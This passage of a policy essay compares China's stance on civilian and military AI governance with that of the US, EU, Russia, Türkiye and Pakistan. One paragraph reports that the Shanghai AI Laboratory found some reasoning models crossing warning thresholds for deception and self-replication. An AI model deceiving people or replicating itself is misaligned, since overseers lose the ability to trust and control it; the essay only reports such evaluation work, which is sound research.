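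Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 pledge on AI *anquan* contributed to these standards. Colville concludes that the companies probably understand the pledge in the same way, as a party-led initiative that puts political security first. That goes a little too far, because a company has good reason to help write a standard it will have to meet, whatever it thinks about catastrophic risk.

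His other argument is harder to answer. Some Western safety researchers count AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk. By that definition, the Chinese standards add to the danger, and more Chinese work on "AI safety" could make the world less safe.

### Work on catastrophic risk

The best reply to Colville is that Chinese institutes also test for dangers that have nothing to do with party ideology. CAICT, for example, has tested whether coding models would help an attacker. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed member of CnAISDA, covered a wider range of dangers in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which assessed recent models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, deception, self-replication, and collusion between models.

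Safety researchers in London or San Francisco would recognise nearly all of the laboratory's methods and findings. The laboratory used two kinds of threshold. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, while one that crosses a "red line" should not be developed or deployed any further. No model crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception, and the laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

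The CAC can keep a model off the market if it fails the content tests, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory is not a regulator, so a red line in its report doesn't bind Zhipu or DeepSeek. No national law requires them to test for severe risks. Colville is therefore right about what the Chinese state enforces, but the Western researchers he criticises are also right that people in China are working seriously on catastrophic risk.

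Content control also has little to do with most of what China has signed abroad. The Bletchley Declaration doesn't mention socialist values, and the dangers it describes are the same for every government that signed it. The criticism applies mainly to China's domestic standards. Those would be poor evidence of openness even without the political questions, because Chinese companies must follow them.

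### What foreigners can check

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is another test of civilian openness, and no Chinese company had signed it by January 2026. The code is voluntary, but it shows developers how to meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most powerful models have to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed by the same date, Bruun and colleagues report in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

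Chinese developers may have less to gain, since a company with few paying customers in Europe has little reason to take on EU paperwork. Even so, they have been more willing to promise safety than to accept rules that foreigners can check them against, which is consistent with the missing safety frameworks of the three Chinese companies that made the Seoul commitments.

But the contrast remains even though the civilian texts are weak. If signing a non-binding text had no drawbacks, China could have endorsed the Blueprint as easily as it signed the Bletchley Declaration. It didn't endorse the Blueprint, which suggests that Beijing sees some drawback in military texts that it doesn't see in civilian ones. The sceptics' point does leave less to explain, because China has been willing to discuss and describe the risks of civilian AI, which is much less than opening its laboratories.

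### Military exemptions in civilian AI rules

The second objection starts from the fact that other governments also leave their armed forces out of civilian AI rules. Article 2(3) of the EU's 2024 AI Act, for example, exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company operates them. The Act's preamble gives two reasons for exempting military systems: member states have particular responsibilities for defence, and international law is a more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

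The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. Suppose a company sells the same image-recognition software to a port authority and a navy. The software has a civilian purpose too, so the Act covers it. A separate version built only for the navy is exempt, but it loses the exemption if the police later use it to watch a harbour.

Bruun and colleagues describe the separation of military from civilian AI as the EU's traditional approach, and say the Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 departs from it. The strategy makes defence one of 11 flagship sectors and aims to speed up the use of AI in military command and control. But it promotes military AI without regulating it, and the AI Act's exemption for military AI still stands.

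The civilian AI summits similarly separate civilian from military AI. Like the Bletchley Declaration, the main statement of the 2025 Paris summit leaves out armed forces. Its six priorities include access to AI, jobs and sustainability. The same summit produced a separate declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons. At the United Nations, the mandates of the new scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other interested parties, cover only non-military AI.

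The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, so it is not unusual that a Chinese internet regulator writes no rules for the PLA, or that Chinese diplomats signed the Bletchley Declaration without mentioning drones. But a government that treats civilian and military AI separately can still join agreements on military AI. France, Germany and the Netherlands are all covered by the AI Act, and they endorsed the REAIM declaration in A Coruña.

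### The United States from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the United States was more open than China to international texts on military AI. It endorsed the Blueprint and voted for that year's UN resolutions on military AI and on autonomous weapons. But in 2025, under Donald Trump, it voted against the follow-up resolutions.

*A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025), an editorial for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, quotes more of the American explanation for the vote on military AI. The delegation feared centralised control over both the technology and "the United States of America's warfighters". It also said that an attempt to settle the future of AI at the United Nations would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty". Jin Liang made a similar complaint in Beijing Daily about a text from outside the United Nations, arguing that China should not have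 to accept outside interference in its security. The Americans, however, were objecting to the United Nations itself.

The vote may reveal little about American views on military AI in particular. In the same session the United States also opposed resolutions on an arms race in outer space, on disarmament and development, and on environmental norms in arms control, all of which had passed without a vote in recent years. An administration that opposed so many UN texts would probably have opposed this one even without a military AI programme to protect.

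The United States did not join the A Coruña declaration in February 2026. That June, it also missed the UN meeting on military AI in Geneva, which China attended. According to Klare, the experts there discussed the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used that year to help identify targets in Iran.

The two governments also argued over AI in the UN Security Council that September. According to CNews, China called for restrictions and close cooperation, while the American representative opposed global governance of AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing position would help "some major powers" preserve their technological superiority.

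Trump more or less confirmed this a few days later. As Xi's visit to Washington ended, Trump told reporters who asked about AI that he would rather not "integrate" with China because the United States was at least a year ahead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News. He was talking about AI in general, and he and Xi had just agreed on the incident channel, so this was not a statement of policy on military AI. But the leader of the country that is ahead was unusually direct in admitting a motive for secrecy.

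Trump's reasoning gives the stronger side a motive for secrecy, since sharing would help its rival catch up. That weakens the explanation from military secrecy, which relies partly on the idea that a weaker force has more to lose from openness. If both sides have reasons to be guarded, the PLA's being behind can't be what sets China apart.

In A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a "prisoner's dilemma", as Jin did, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. Unlike China, the Netherlands endorsed the declaration anyway.

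### Russia, Türkiye and Pakistan

Comparing China with the United States alone could mislead, because American policy changed so much with the presidency. The table also includes Russia, which is another nuclear power, and Türkiye, a middle power that Human Rights Watch (2024) lists with China among the states investing heavily in military AI.

| Text | China | United States | Russia | Türkiye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
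| UN resolution on LAWS, 2023 | Abstained | Voted for | Voted against | Abstained |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Voted for | Voted against | Voted against | Co-sponsored |
| UN resolution on LAWS, 2025 | Abstained | Voted against | Voted against | Abstained |
| A Coruña declaration, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Endorsed |

Russia separates civilian from military AI more sharply than China does. At the Geneva meeting in June 2026, its representative was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures" on military AI, according to Klare. Five months later, Russia won a UN committee's approval for its own AI resolution, which excludes military uses. The resolution calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and warns against letting a few companies and states monopolise it. China, India and Brazil voted for it, according to Nakanune, a Russian news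 site. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected.

Russia is therefore a clear example of a military power that promotes civilian AI diplomacy while resisting limits on military AI. The parallel with China is imperfect because Russia's resolution is mostly about development and access, and Russia has not played a comparable part in the safety summits. France did not invite it to the Paris summit.

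The comparison with Türkiye is less favorable to China. Like China, Türkiye abstained in the 2023 and 2025 votes on autonomous weapons, which suggests that it also wants to remain free to build them. But it co-sponsored the UN resolution on military AI and endorsed the A Coruña declaration. A government can evidently keep that freedom and still join a general text on responsible use. However, Türkiye has no nuclear weapons and so has less to protect, and it belongs to NATO, many of whose members also endorsed the declaration.

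Neither of these reasons applies to Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, a stronger rival in India, and close ties to China. Pakistan abstained on the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, as China did. But it co-sponsored the resolution on military AI, and in September 2025 it was one of 42 states that said they were ready to move towards negotiations on autonomous weapons. Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) also lists Pakistan among its 45 endorsers, ten more than when the summit closed. France and the United Kingdom endorsed it too, although both voted against the resolution on AI in nuclear command. Three of the nine nuclear-armed states have therefore accepted the declaration, including Pakistan, a weaker power with a good deal to keep secret.

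The A Coruña declaration was also easier for a nuclear power to accept than the Blueprint. An independent commission set up by the first REAIM summit had recommended a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the declaration left this out, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Since the declaration had no nuclear clause like the one in the Blueprint, China must have refused it for another reason, such as the forum or the level of detail.

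### Whether China is more guarded than its peers

Whether China's caution on military AI stands out depends on the year. In September 2024 China was more guarded than the United States and most of its allies, but it was not alone. Communications of the ACM's *Global Blueprint for Regulating Military AI Proving Elusive* lists Russia and Israel with China among the military powers that did not back the Blueprint.

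China's position barely changed over the next two years, so the comparison shifted mainly because the United States changed its position. In 2024 China appeared to be holding back while the United States, the other leading AI power, moved ahead, but by 2026 the United States was the more reluctant of the two in most multilateral forums.

A government's failure to sign at A Coruña is also weaker evidence than its absence from the Blueprint, because it could have had reasons unrelated to China or AI. Several delegates and attendees told Reuters that tensions between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements, according to The Straits Times.

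On autonomous weapons, China has been less of an obstacle than several other powers. In September 2026, Lex International named the United States, Russia, India and Israel, but not China, as key opponents of treaty negotiations, The Express Tribune reports. But during the CCW talks in 2025, China joined Israel, Russia and the United States in insisting on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of these weapons. Most states wanted to drop it, according to Bruun and colleagues, because governments might otherwise claim that the rules didn't cover a weapon that only injures people or destroys equipment.

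China and the United States differ more over which forum to use than over how cautious to be. China is most comfortable at the United Nations, while the Trump administration objects to UN involvement in AI on principle. The United States would therefore probably not support a text on military AI negotiated there. The REAIM summits have now lost the support of both countries.

In bilateral talks, China was the more guarded side until the Lima statement of November 2024. It was less clear which side was more guarded by late 2026, when disagreements within the American administration were reportedly delaying the memorandum on military crises.

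China still discloses less than the United States about its own rules for military AI. The Pentagon has a public directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, that requires senior officials to review certain systems before the armed forces develop or field them. Outsiders can criticise the directive and ask whether a particular drone was reviewed. China has published principles for military AI, but no comparable PLA rule is publicly known, so foreign governments can't tell who in China would have to approve such a weapon or what tests it would have to pass.
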